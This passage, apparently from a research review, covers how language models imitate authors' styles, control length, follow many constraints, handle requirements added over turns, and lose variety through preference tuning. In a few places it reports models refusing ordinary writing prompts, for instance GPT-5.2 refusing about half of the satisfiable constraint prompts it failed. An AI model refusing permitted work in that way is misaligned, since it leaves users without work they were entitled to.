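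Writers and models got the same instructions, which contained twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain, drawn from a real passage by the author. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no time limit and earned 75 dollars for each passage of 200 to 450 words. They wrote 150 passages, three for each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author, for another 150.

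Then the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors from the list. They cut the books into passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. Each training example paired a request to write that content in the author's style with the original passage. They left out the passage that the writers and models would later have to recreate. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompt had.

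The judges saw one human passage and one AI passage without being told which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, with the author's original passage for comparison, the one closer to it in style. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 college-educated lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. Writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often the AI passage won.

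| Judges and question | AI wins with prompting (150 pairs) | AI wins after fine-tuning (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Expert writers, closeness of style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers, closeness of style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The expert writers almost completely reversed their view of style, but the evidence that they preferred the fine-tuned model on quality is weaker. They preferred it in 62.2 per cent of 90 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, or more if results for the same author are correlated. The experts agreed with each other moderately well, while the lay readers hardly agreed at all. One lay reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for long sentences.

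The two columns differ in authors and models as well as training method. The first covers 50 authors and three models, and the second covers 30 living authors and only GPT-4o, the only one of the three models that the researchers could fine-tune through its maker's service. Those differences probably don't account for a change from 28 to 81 per cent, but they make the exact size of the effect uncertain.

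The fine-tuned model may also have borrowed phrases from the books. The researchers found little overlap between the AI passages and the originals they were recreating, but that comparison wouldn't detect phrases from elsewhere in the author's work. Gupta and Ishihara's result is a reason to look there.

*SeenRef* (2026) used LLM judges to compare a model fine-tuned on one author's comments with a model fine-tuned on a different author's. Claude judges picked the right author's model 75.4 per cent of the time when they saw texts by the first author that had been used in training, but only 63.4 per cent of the time when they saw unseen texts by the same author. Some of the apparent skill at imitation therefore came from familiarity with the training texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's result avoids this problem because their judges saw passages that had been kept out of training.

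### Did fine-tuning teach the style or uncover it?

GPT-4o failed to imitate Rachel Cusk and Kazuo Ishiguro when it was only prompted (first column of that table), but after a modest amount of further training it beat trained human imitators (second column). Failure under prompting is therefore poor evidence that a model can't learn a style.

Fine-tuning may have caused the change by weakening default habits that had suppressed a style the model could already produce. If so, a better prompt or a less heavily tuned model might achieve something similar. Alternatively, the model may have learned the style from the books, in which case no prompt of ordinary length would have been enough.

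Some evidence supports the first explanation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a companion analysis, ran an AI detector on the passages. The expert readers tended to dislike passages from prompted models that the detector flagged strongly, but this tendency largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the habits that put experts off, such as clichés and overly ornate language.

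The *SeenRef* comparisons suggest that a good part of the benefit of fine-tuning may come from moving the model away from its default style, with a smaller part specific to the author. With unseen texts as the reference, Claude judges preferred the right author's model to the untuned model 86.2 per cent of the time, but to a model tuned on the wrong author only 63.4 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning only removed default habits, the two tuned models should have done about equally well. The same division may not hold for novelists, because the judges were LLMs reading comments and two authors can resemble each other. The imitation also fell short of the author's real text, which the judges preferred 89.1 per cent of the time.

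Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't test that harder comparison, because readers might have recognised the real passages or found them online. They also didn't test whether a model could sustain a voice for more than 450 words, or invent the content as well as write the prose.

The main obstacle for most people is that fine-tuning used more text than they can supply. A novelist with several published books has enough, but the writer with three sea stories is in much the same position as Wang and colleagues' bloggers, whose styles the models mostly failed to reproduce from five samples. Describing what makes her stories distinctive, as Park and colleagues did for Korean verse, may help her more than adding a fourth story to the prompt.

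## Why do models miss exact lengths and long lists of requirements?

Models often miss requirements like "exactly 100 words" or a list of ten simple rules, even though these are easier to put into words than the style of the writer with three sea stories. They miss exact lengths mainly because they lose count while writing. They miss long lists because a small chance of failing each requirement adds up to a large chance of failing at least one. Conversations add another difficulty, since people often mention a requirement only after the model has started the story.

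### How a model loses count

To end a story at exactly 100 words, a model has to keep track of how many words it has written and plan the last sentence to end on the 100th. Counting is hard because a word can be more than one token, so even a perfect count of tokens wouldn't give the number of words. Planning the ending is hard because the model can't go back and delete text. If a sentence ends at word 97, the model has to find a three-word ending or miss the target.

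At every step, the model assigns some probability to a token that ends the answer. If the model lacks a good count of its words, that probability probably depends on whether the text looks finished, and so on how long such texts usually are. Models should then overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones, and they roughly do. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) had six models summarise Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders at lengths from 20 to 5,000 words. Most models tended to write too much, particularly when the target was short. In *LIFEBench* (2025), models were least reliable on long targets and often fell well short of the maximum length their vendors claim.

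This problem is old. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared large models with smaller fine-tuned ones on a range of tasks, including one on planning sentences. The large models matched or beat the small ones on some tasks but struggled with fine-grained hard constraints. This is consistent with the tests described earlier, in which text-davinci-002 never produced exactly twenty of anything.

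In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested counting separately from writing. Three small models wrote summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, and each then estimated the length of its own summaries. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. Better counting also tended to go with better length control. For example, Llama 3.1 8B counted words better than tokens, and it missed its targets by 33 words on average when they were set in words, but by 109 tokens when they were set in tokens.

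Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, report even worse counting. Eleven models averaged below 20 per cent accuracy on sentences of only ten words. But the models were asked "How many tokens are in the sentence above?" and scored against the number of words (or characters, in Chinese), so some may have counted something else.

A model can keep a useful running count over a short stretch of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of a fixed width. They found that the model internally represents the number of characters in the line so far and compares it with the line's width to decide when to start a new one. They confirmed that the model uses these representations by intervening on them. A story of several hundred words, however, needs a count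 that stays accurate for much longer.

### Putting the count on the page

Xie and Lee's remedy is a prompt that makes the model count down as it writes. The model puts a number before every word, starting at the target length and going down by one each time, and stops at zero. A four-word sentence would come out as "4 The 3 sea 2 was 1 grey 0", and a program then removes the numbers. The model only ever has to subtract one, because the previous number is already in the text.

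The table shows how often GPT-4.1 hit the target exactly.

| Test | Plain request | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 1 to 1,000 words | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| News summaries of 50 words | 18.1% | 85.8% |
| Varied instructions (MT-Bench-LI) | 9.7% | 74.9% |
| *LIFEBench*, 16 to 8,192 words or characters | 4.5% | 39.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a different result for MT-Bench-LI, a rise from below 30 per cent to above 95. This doesn't match the results table, but it is close to the figures in an appendix for news summaries as long as the original summaries (30.4 and 96.0 per cent). The table's lower figures are safer to use, and they still show a large improvement.

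The countdown also made the answers worse. On MT-Bench-LI, an LLM judge's average score for GPT-4.1 fell from 4.84 to 4.06, although the abstract describes quality as preserved. When the model wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, the score was 5.33, and 66.9 per cent of answers had the exact length. Composing and counting at once seems harder than doing one after the other, so someone who needs a story of exactly 300 words should probably ask for a draft first.

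Some models handled the countdown badly. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers), hit 41.6 per cent of free-text targets with a plain request, far more than GPT-4.1. The countdown raised this to 51.2 per cent, but the average error grew from 34 words to 347 because the model sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers.

Xiao and colleagues had a program do the counting. The program paused the model at the end of each sentence, inserted the current length into the text and let the model continue. This raised the share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target from 6.1 to 47.5 per cent, and the share with exactly the right number of sentences from 35.6 to 79.5 per cent. Quality scores hardly changed, perhaps because the program interrupted the model between sentences instead of between words. On general questions, however,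 the models sometimes reached the target but gave worse answers. The method also needs software that can interrupt a model as it writes, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

### Training on length

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to train the skill into the model, using reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can calculate:

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

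Here L is the number of words the model wrote and c is the number requested. If the request is for a 200-word story, a 180-word story misses by a tenth of the target and scores 0.9. A 240-word story scores 0.8, and a story of 400 words or more scores 0. A 199-word story scores 0.995, so this reward trains a model to get close to the requested length but barely favors an exact match.

The training compares several answers to the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Suppose the request is for a 200-word story and the model writes four, of 180, 240, 150 and 300 words. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.74 and a standard deviation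 of about 0.15. The 150-word story gets an adjusted score of about +0.08, so training makes it a little more probable even though it is a quarter too short. Zhang and colleagues point out this weakness.

They added a second task, in which the model sees a text it has just written and learns to answer how many words it contains. Even texts that missed their target are useful for this, because a program can count the words in any text. The counting task's weight is highest at the start of training and falls to zero by the end.

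They trained four models of three to eight billion parameters. On *LIFEBench*'s length score, where higher is better, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 53.8 to 70.9 with the length reward alone and to 80.6 with both tasks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.9 to 67.4 with the length reward alone and to 77.5 with both tasks. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples of the right length lowered both models' scores.

The training also lowered some benchmark scores, and the paper understates the losses. It reports a maximum loss of 2.02 points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but its own results show Llama 3.1 8B falling from 82.5 to 74.5 on grade-school mathematics. The same model lost 4.5 points on IFEval.

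Zhang and colleagues also trained models only to count, not to hit a target length. This barely changed their scores on *LIFEBench*: Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. But after further training with the length reward, these models scored 3.93 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone. Being able to measure the length of a finished text evidently isn't enough to control the length of a new one, though it makes training with the reward more effective.

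That seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding that giving a model the count helps immediately, without training. Timing may explain the difference. Their program supplied the count while the model could still change what came next, whereas the counting task used only completed texts.

### How small failure rates compound

A length limit is usually one of several requirements. Suppose a model meets each requirement independently with probability p. Its chance of meeting all n requirements is then pⁿ. With ten requirements and p = 0.9, that is about 35 per cent.

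| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 5 met | All 10 met | All 20 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The model in the first row meets nine of ten requirements on average, an adherence of 90 per cent, but about two thirds of its stories miss at least one. To meet all ten in 90 per cent of its stories, it would need to meet each requirement about 99 per cent of the time.

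The calculation assumes that a requirement is as easy to meet in a list as it is alone, and that failures are independent. Either assumption could be wrong. If failures tend to occur in the same stories, as in the IFEval example earlier, more stories will meet every requirement than the calculation predicts.

### Are failures independent?

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gave each one between one and ten compatible instructions that a program could check. They tried to predict how often a model would follow all of them. With ten instructions, multiplying each instruction's success rate when given alone produced predictions that were off by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using their success rates within lists of ten instead reduced the average error to 0.02.

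So failures were close to independent, but instructions were harder to follow when given together. In an extreme case from the same researchers' test of programming style, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code under a maximum length 99 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, but 20 per cent of the time when there were five others.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a larger test, with 15 models and up to 12 constraints per prompt. Her 36 types of constraint range from including a given word to writing a sentence that correctly gives its own word count. On average, the models met 72 per cent of constraints that came alone, and each additional constraint reduced the rate to 92.2 per cent of what it had been. The rate with k constraints is therefore about

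72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight constraints this gives 41 per cent, and the models met all eight in 5.7 per cent of cases. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so joint success is approximately the product of the separate rates. But 0.41 to the eighth power is about 0.08 per cent, roughly a seventieth of the observed figure.

Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. Suppose one model in ten meets 90 per cent of constraints, the other nine meet 35 per cent, and each model's failures are independent of one another. The average rate is 40.5 per cent. The strong model meets all eight constraints in a prompt 43 per cent of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall success rate is 4.3 per cent, nearly all of it from the strong model.

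Vasileva also measured directly whether constraints fail independently, using a correlation that is 0 when two constraints fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. She took the median over the models for each pair of constraints, and the average of these medians was only 0.067. The highest values were about 0.5, for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic tends to fail along with a sentence count, because both need the right number of sentences.

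However, some models behave differently from the median. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4 per cent of all constraints and got 22.4 per cent of prompts completely right, which is only possible if nearly every answer met all of its constraints or none. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as extreme, at 42.1 and 39.4 per cent. Such models seem to fail whole answers at a time, for instance by refusing or by using up the permitted length on reasoning. Among the prompts that could be satisfied, GPT-5.2 refused about half of those it failed. When DeepSeek was given more room to write, its success rate dropped below half at five constraints instead of three, so part of the apparent limit came from the test's settings.

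The same threshold was seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Vasileva compares a ceiling of five or six constraints with the limits of human working memory, though she doesn't claim a shared mechanism. The ceiling depends heavily on the type of constraint, and many of those in this test are deliberately awkward. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, lists of much simpler rules, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly.

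*ULTRABENCH* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025) tested models on prompts with about 70 requirements each, including style and word count. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B met more than 70 per cent of individual requirements but consistently failed to meet all of them. This is only weak evidence that meeting one requirement affects the chance of meeting another. Even if the requirements were independent, a model with a 99 per cent chance of meeting each one would meet all 70 only about half the time, and a model with a 70 per cent chance would almost never do so.

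### Which requirements fail first

Yun and colleagues found that models had much more trouble meeting structural and formatting requirements than those about content or style. Vasileva similarly found that, as she added constraints, success rates fell about twice as fast for those on structure as for those on words. The models always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40 per cent of the time over the whole test. They included required words 98 per cent of the time when that was the only constraint and 80 per cent over the whole test. A model has to keep track of the paragraph count until the end of the text, but it can meet a required-word constraint by including the word once.

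*ComplexIF*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports a similar split. The 14 models it tested met 37.5 per cent of individual format constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, and 90.6 per cent of requirements such as keeping a persona or writing for a given audience. But a program checked the first kind, while LLM judges checked most of the second, and judges can be lenient. Harada and colleagues found that when prompts had ten instructions, GPT-4o as a judge passed 65.7 per cent of answers as fully correct, while a program passed 21.3 per cent. Lenient judging may therefore explain part of the gap between format and stylistic requirements.

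A model that meets each stylistic requirement about 90 per cent of the time will still often miss at least one when a task has several. The tasks had 6.8 on average, so if failures were independent, a model would meet all of them in about 51 per cent of tasks (0.906 to the power of 6.8). The actual share ranged from 53.0 to 76.5 per cent, so failures clustered somewhat in the same tasks, or the easier tasks raised the figure.

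The evidence on whether the order of requirements matters is mixed. The models Yun and colleagues tested followed requirements near the end of the prompt more often than earlier ones. Vasileva shuffled her constraints and found that position had almost no effect, but her lists were far shorter.

### What helps with a long list

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model for a plan before the answer made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and correct its answer let it handle one or two more constraints before its success rate fell below half, and so did generating five answers and keeping any that passed.

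Five attempts helped less than they would have if each attempt were independent. A model that succeeds on 30 per cent of prompts would then succeed at least once in five attempts 83 per cent of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts. The models wrote a different text every time but often failed the same prompts, so a writer whose story has broken a rule twice should probably change the request instead of generating a third story.

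More reasoning does help. When Xu and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.5 27B, the share of tasks in which it met every format constraint rose from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent, though it produced roughly eight times as much text. Without reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter version scored only about 7 points higher than the 4-billion one. The gain from reasoning doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of planning in Vasileva's test, because long reasoning leaves room to draft and check an answer as well as plan it.

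### Requirements that arrive during a conversation

A story can meet every requirement and still be incoherent. CS4, a 2024 benchmark by Atmakuru and colleagues, gave models increasingly long lists of constraints for writing a story and examined both the coherence of the results and how many constraints they met. It put each list into a single prompt, but people using a chatbot tend to add requirements as they think of them.

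Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. People wrote 160 story tasks in six genres, and more than a third of the tasks were comedy. Six open-weight models (models anyone can download), most of them small, attempted each task both with the full request given at once and with the same request split into pieces over five to nine turns, replying after each piece.

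In one task, the model writes a story about an android maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. Later turns require the second person, the phrase "cold silicon dawn", a revelation that a broken memory chip has made her think she is human, and an ending in which she opens a room full of sleeping children. A model given the chip requirement in the fifth turn has already written several versions of the story without it. It can then rebuild the story around the revelation, but inserting it into the existing draft is easier.

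Only the final reply counted, so a model that replied with just a new ending would lose marks for everything it left out. LLM judges scored each final story against a checklist, giving half marks for partly met requirements, and rated five aspects of quality from 1 to 5. Average adherence was 0.852 when models received the whole request at once and 0.742 when they received it in pieces. The rating for structure and coherence fell the most, from 3.23 to 2.76.

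Singh and colleagues combined these two scores into a measure they call Creative Integrity:

Creative Integrity = A × (S − 1) / 4

A is adherence, from 0 to 1, and S is the rating for structure and coherence. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts S on the same scale as A. A story that meets 80 per cent of its requirements and has a structure rating of 3 scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Because the measure multiplies the two parts, a story that meets every requirement but has the lowest rating for structure scores zero.

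Creative Integrity averaged 0.488 when models received complete requests and 0.347 when they received requests in pieces, so they kept 71.2 per cent of it. Weaker structure accounts for more of the loss than forgotten requirements do. When requests came in pieces, average adherence was 87 per cent of its level for complete requests, while average structure, on the 0 to 1 scale, was 79 per cent. The models varied widely, with Gemma 4 12B keeping 87.8 per cent of its Creative Integrity and Granite 4 H Tiny keeping only 45.4 per cent.

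A story might have a poor structure only because it leaves out something the user asked for. To test this, the researchers looked at the 180 pairs of stories (out of 960) in which both versions had the same adherence score. Stories from complete requests still scored 0.24 points higher for structure, about half the original gap, while the stories written in pieces scored higher for originality and characterisation. Equal adherence scores don't mean both stories met the same requirements, and these pairs may not be typical. But the result fits the idea that a model can meet a requirement and still fail to work it into the plot.

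Three people also rated 50 of the pairs without knowing which version was which. They preferred the structure of stories from complete requests by 0.53 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.74), close to the LLM judges' 0.48. They also preferred the craft and use of genre in those stories. Individual ratings varied a lot, and on originality the judges slightly favoured the stories written in pieces, while people leaned towards those from complete requests. The human ratings therefore support the judges' structure scores reasonably well, but the adherence scores depend mainly on the judges.

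In an apparent contradiction, Xu and colleagues found that models met format constraints equally often in conversations of four to ten turns, regardless of the conversation's length or whether the constraint came in the first turn or the last. But they didn't compare these conversations with a single complete request. They also used a strong model's answers as the earlier replies, so the model under test never had to fix its own drafts. Models did have to do this in Singh and colleagues' test, which suggests that over a few turns, they have less trouble remembering a requirement than changing an existing story.

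Forgetting matters in longer conversations. Kutomanov's review describes SEQUOR, a 50-turn test in which accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent for a single constraint and by more than 40 per cent when constraints arrived one after another. It also describes a test with questions about images, where repeating all the requirements at the end of the conversation raised the share of them that models met by 22.3 points on average.

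Repeating the list may not be enough for a story, because the old drafts are still in the conversation. A writer who has worked out what she wants over eight turns can start a new conversation with one request that includes all of it. This gives the model the same conditions as the complete requests in Singh and colleagues' test.

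## Why do tuned models fall back on a default style, and can an instruction remove it?

Models sometimes fail to follow requests that are short, clear and complete from the start. When Heuser asked Gemini Pro for unrhymed verse, 88 per cent of its poems rhymed. The other 12 per cent show that the model can write without rhyme, and the task involves no counting or earlier drafts. Training is a likelier cause, because rewarding a model for answers that people like can turn a mild preference into something close to a rule.

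### How a mild preference becomes a habit

For a single prompt, reward training with a penalty for drift looks for the probabilities π(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sums run over all possible answers y. r(y) is the reward for an answer, π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gives it, and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the InstructGPT objective without its optional last term. The solution is

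π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / penalty strength), and Z is the number that makes the results add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the solution to get r(y) = β log( Z π*(y) / π₀(y) ) and put that into the first expression, which becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first term is fixed. The sum in the second term is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so no other set of probabilities does better than π*. DPO is designed to reach the same solution by a different method.

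Suppose a model asked for a poem is equally likely to write rhymed or free verse. The reward model scores rhymed poems higher by 1, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of rhyme by exp(1 / 0.2), or about 148, so the model then rhymes 99.3 per cent of its poems.

A reward gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of raters would prefer the rhymed poem. More than a quarter would rather have free verse, but the model now writes it less than 1 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the share of rhymed poems would be 73 per cent, the same as the share of raters who prefer them. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a gap of 0.1 would make 99.3 per cent of the poems rhyme, even though that gap predicts that only 52.5 per cent of raters prefer rhyme. Real training can stop well before it reaches this solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the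 change better than its final size.

### When a request for free verse works

A request for free verse can change both parts of the formula. It makes free verse more probable under the starting model, and it may change the rewards. Suppose the starting model writes free verse 95 per cent of the time in response to the request. With β again at 0.2, how often the trained model does so depends on how the reward model scores poems written for that request.

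| Reward scores when the user asks for free verse | Poems that rhyme after training |
|---|---|
| Free verse higher by 1 | 0.04% |
| No difference | 5% |
| Rhymed verse higher by 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Rhymed verse higher by 1, as before | 88.7% |

In the first row, the reward model takes the request for free verse into account, and training makes the model comply more often. In the last row, the reward model favours rhyme as it does in general, regardless of the request, and training raises the rate of non-compliance from 5 to 89 per cent. The starting model would have to favour free verse by more than 148 to 1 for most poems to be unrhymed after training.

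A reward model could easily fail to account for an unusual request when it scores a response. It learns from comparisons between responses. If few of them involve requests for free verse, or if both poems in a pair rhyme, it has little evidence that rhyme should count against a poem. Common requests such as "write in a friendly tone" presumably appear in the data far more often. This would explain why models do well on broad style requests and badly on less common departures from their default style, though developers rarely publish the preference data that could confirm it.

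### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The formula needs some initial preference to amplify. In the rhyme example, this was a preference for a particular form, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general one. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward for an answer includes a bonus for being typical:

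r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Among answers of equal merit, training raises each probability to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose half of a base model's sad sea stories end with some consolation, 30 per cent end bleakly and 20 per cent end on a joke, and all are equally good. Training then increases the share of consoling endings even if nobody prefers consolation as such. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the shares become about 66, 24 and 11 per cent. If α is three times β, the power is 4 and they become about 87, 11 and 2 per cent.

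To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and found that people rated the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

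That is good evidence that the preference exists, but it doesn't fully establish the cause. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more predictable and more helpful. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole answer.

### Random numbers, games and poems

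A model that has lost variety should do badly at tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested this with the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest test, each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 usable answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and by a standard measure they were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin. Raising the base models' probabilities to a power above 1 would widen that margin in the same way, even if raters had no preference for 7.

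West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter models' win percentage minus their loss percentage. Three of the tuned versions come from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, so the results also show roughly at which stage the score fell.

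| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly unpredictable player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |

In hide-and-seek, the model lost 45 points from SFT and another 36 from DPO, while RLVR made little difference. The reweighting formula covers only DPO and reinforcement learning, so it can't be the whole explanation. SFT presumably narrowed the model because the example answers were narrow, but it doesn't have to have that effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT could raise or lower variety towards the target, depending on the model and the data, and that it wasn't biased towards too little variety or too much.

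The poetry test is the most relevant to creative writing, and also the smallest. West and Potts had three 70-billion-parameter models (the base model, Meta's tuned Llama and the full Tülu 3) write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five random poems from each model and had people compare them in pairs, choosing the more original poem in one set of comparisons, the more pleasant in another and the one they preferred in a third. This made 12 contests of 15 poems, with 60 comparisons in each.

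| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuned Llama | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all three models had been equally good, the base model would have had only about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But each contest counted only the best poem, which favours a model whose output varies a lot, and each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average. The base model's winning coffee poem has adenosine dancing through the speaker's receptors and ends "wake up brain!" Readers found it original, but they generally didn't prefer the base model's poems, which had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

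Raters' preference for poems had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If raters like these supplied the training data, the reward model would learn to score pleasant poems higher, and originality would have almost no effect on the score. Nobody asked the models to be original, so the test measured their defaults, not what they could do on request.

### Asking for several answers at once

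*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of just one joke. The most likely single joke may be the same every time, but a list that repeats it five times is unlikely, so the model has to include others.

The researchers tried this on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 outputs per prompt. They scored variety by how much the outputs for a prompt differed in meaning, with a maximum score of 100. The table gives averages over the models.

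| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for five outputs at once, along with their probabilities, roughly doubled variety for poems and jokes, and human raters also found the outputs more varied. Most of the gain came from asking for five at once. Adding the probabilities contributed only a few points, and even that small gain may not be reliable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also tested asking for probabilities and found that it did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

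*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovers 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, and interprets this as access to the range the model learned before tuning. But when West and Potts asked tuned models for ten random numbers in one answer, the numbers became much more evenly distributed overall mainly because the models avoided repeats. Their sequences most often had no repeats, whereas truly random ones most often have three. A varied list may therefore owe as much to avoiding repetition as to the base model's range, though the difference hardly matters to someone choosing between five openings for a story.

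### How tuned prose differs from base prose

Variety can only be measured across many answers, but a default style should also be visible in single texts. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 human texts from six categories, including fiction, news, academic writing and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. Then they compared the model's continuation with the human author's on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

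Base versions of Llama 3 used most linguistic features at close to human rates. GPT-4o and the tuned versions of Llama 3 wrote denser prose with more nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives (such as "development") at 2.1 times. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23 per cent of its texts. The tuned models and the base models had none of their most overused words in common. The base models' were mostly names and oddities from texts where a model had got stuck repeating itself.

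Model size made little difference. A classifier often confused the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama with each other, but rarely confused a model's writing with a person's. One of the simpler classifiers could tell base Llama from human writing about 75 per cent of the time, and did much better with the tuned models.

The tuned models wrote like this even when the prompt included a 500-word sample and an instruction to match its style. A plain request to match a text evidently doesn't remove the default, at least in models of that generation. Reinhart and colleagues couldn't tell which part of tuning was responsible, because Meta and OpenAI don't publish enough about their methods.

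*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used a similar design and shows which genres tuned models handle poorly. It scored each text on six scales, such as narrative to non-narrative, and compared a model's shift in style with the ordinary change between the first and second parts of a human text. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B was about as close to the human continuation as the author's own opening was. The tuned version did well on many texts but failed completely on some. Its continuations of those texts scored almost the same on two of the scales, even though the originals differed.

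GPT-3.5's chat version differed from its text-completion mode mainly in fiction (humour, mystery, romance and general fiction), while press and academic texts changed little. Fiction is usually at the opposite extreme from informative prose, and the chat version moved it further away, so here tuning didn't simply make every genre more informative. The completion mode is labelled a base model in this comparison, but elsewhere in the benchmark it is described as having also gone through RLHF, so the comparison can't show the effects of any training the two versions shared.

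A prompt could also change GPT-3.5's style substantially without making it more human. Given the long background instructions that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 produced texts that resembled those of newer GPT-4 models more than its own texts from a short prompt. In English, the long prompt put GPT-3.5 near the bottom of the ranking.

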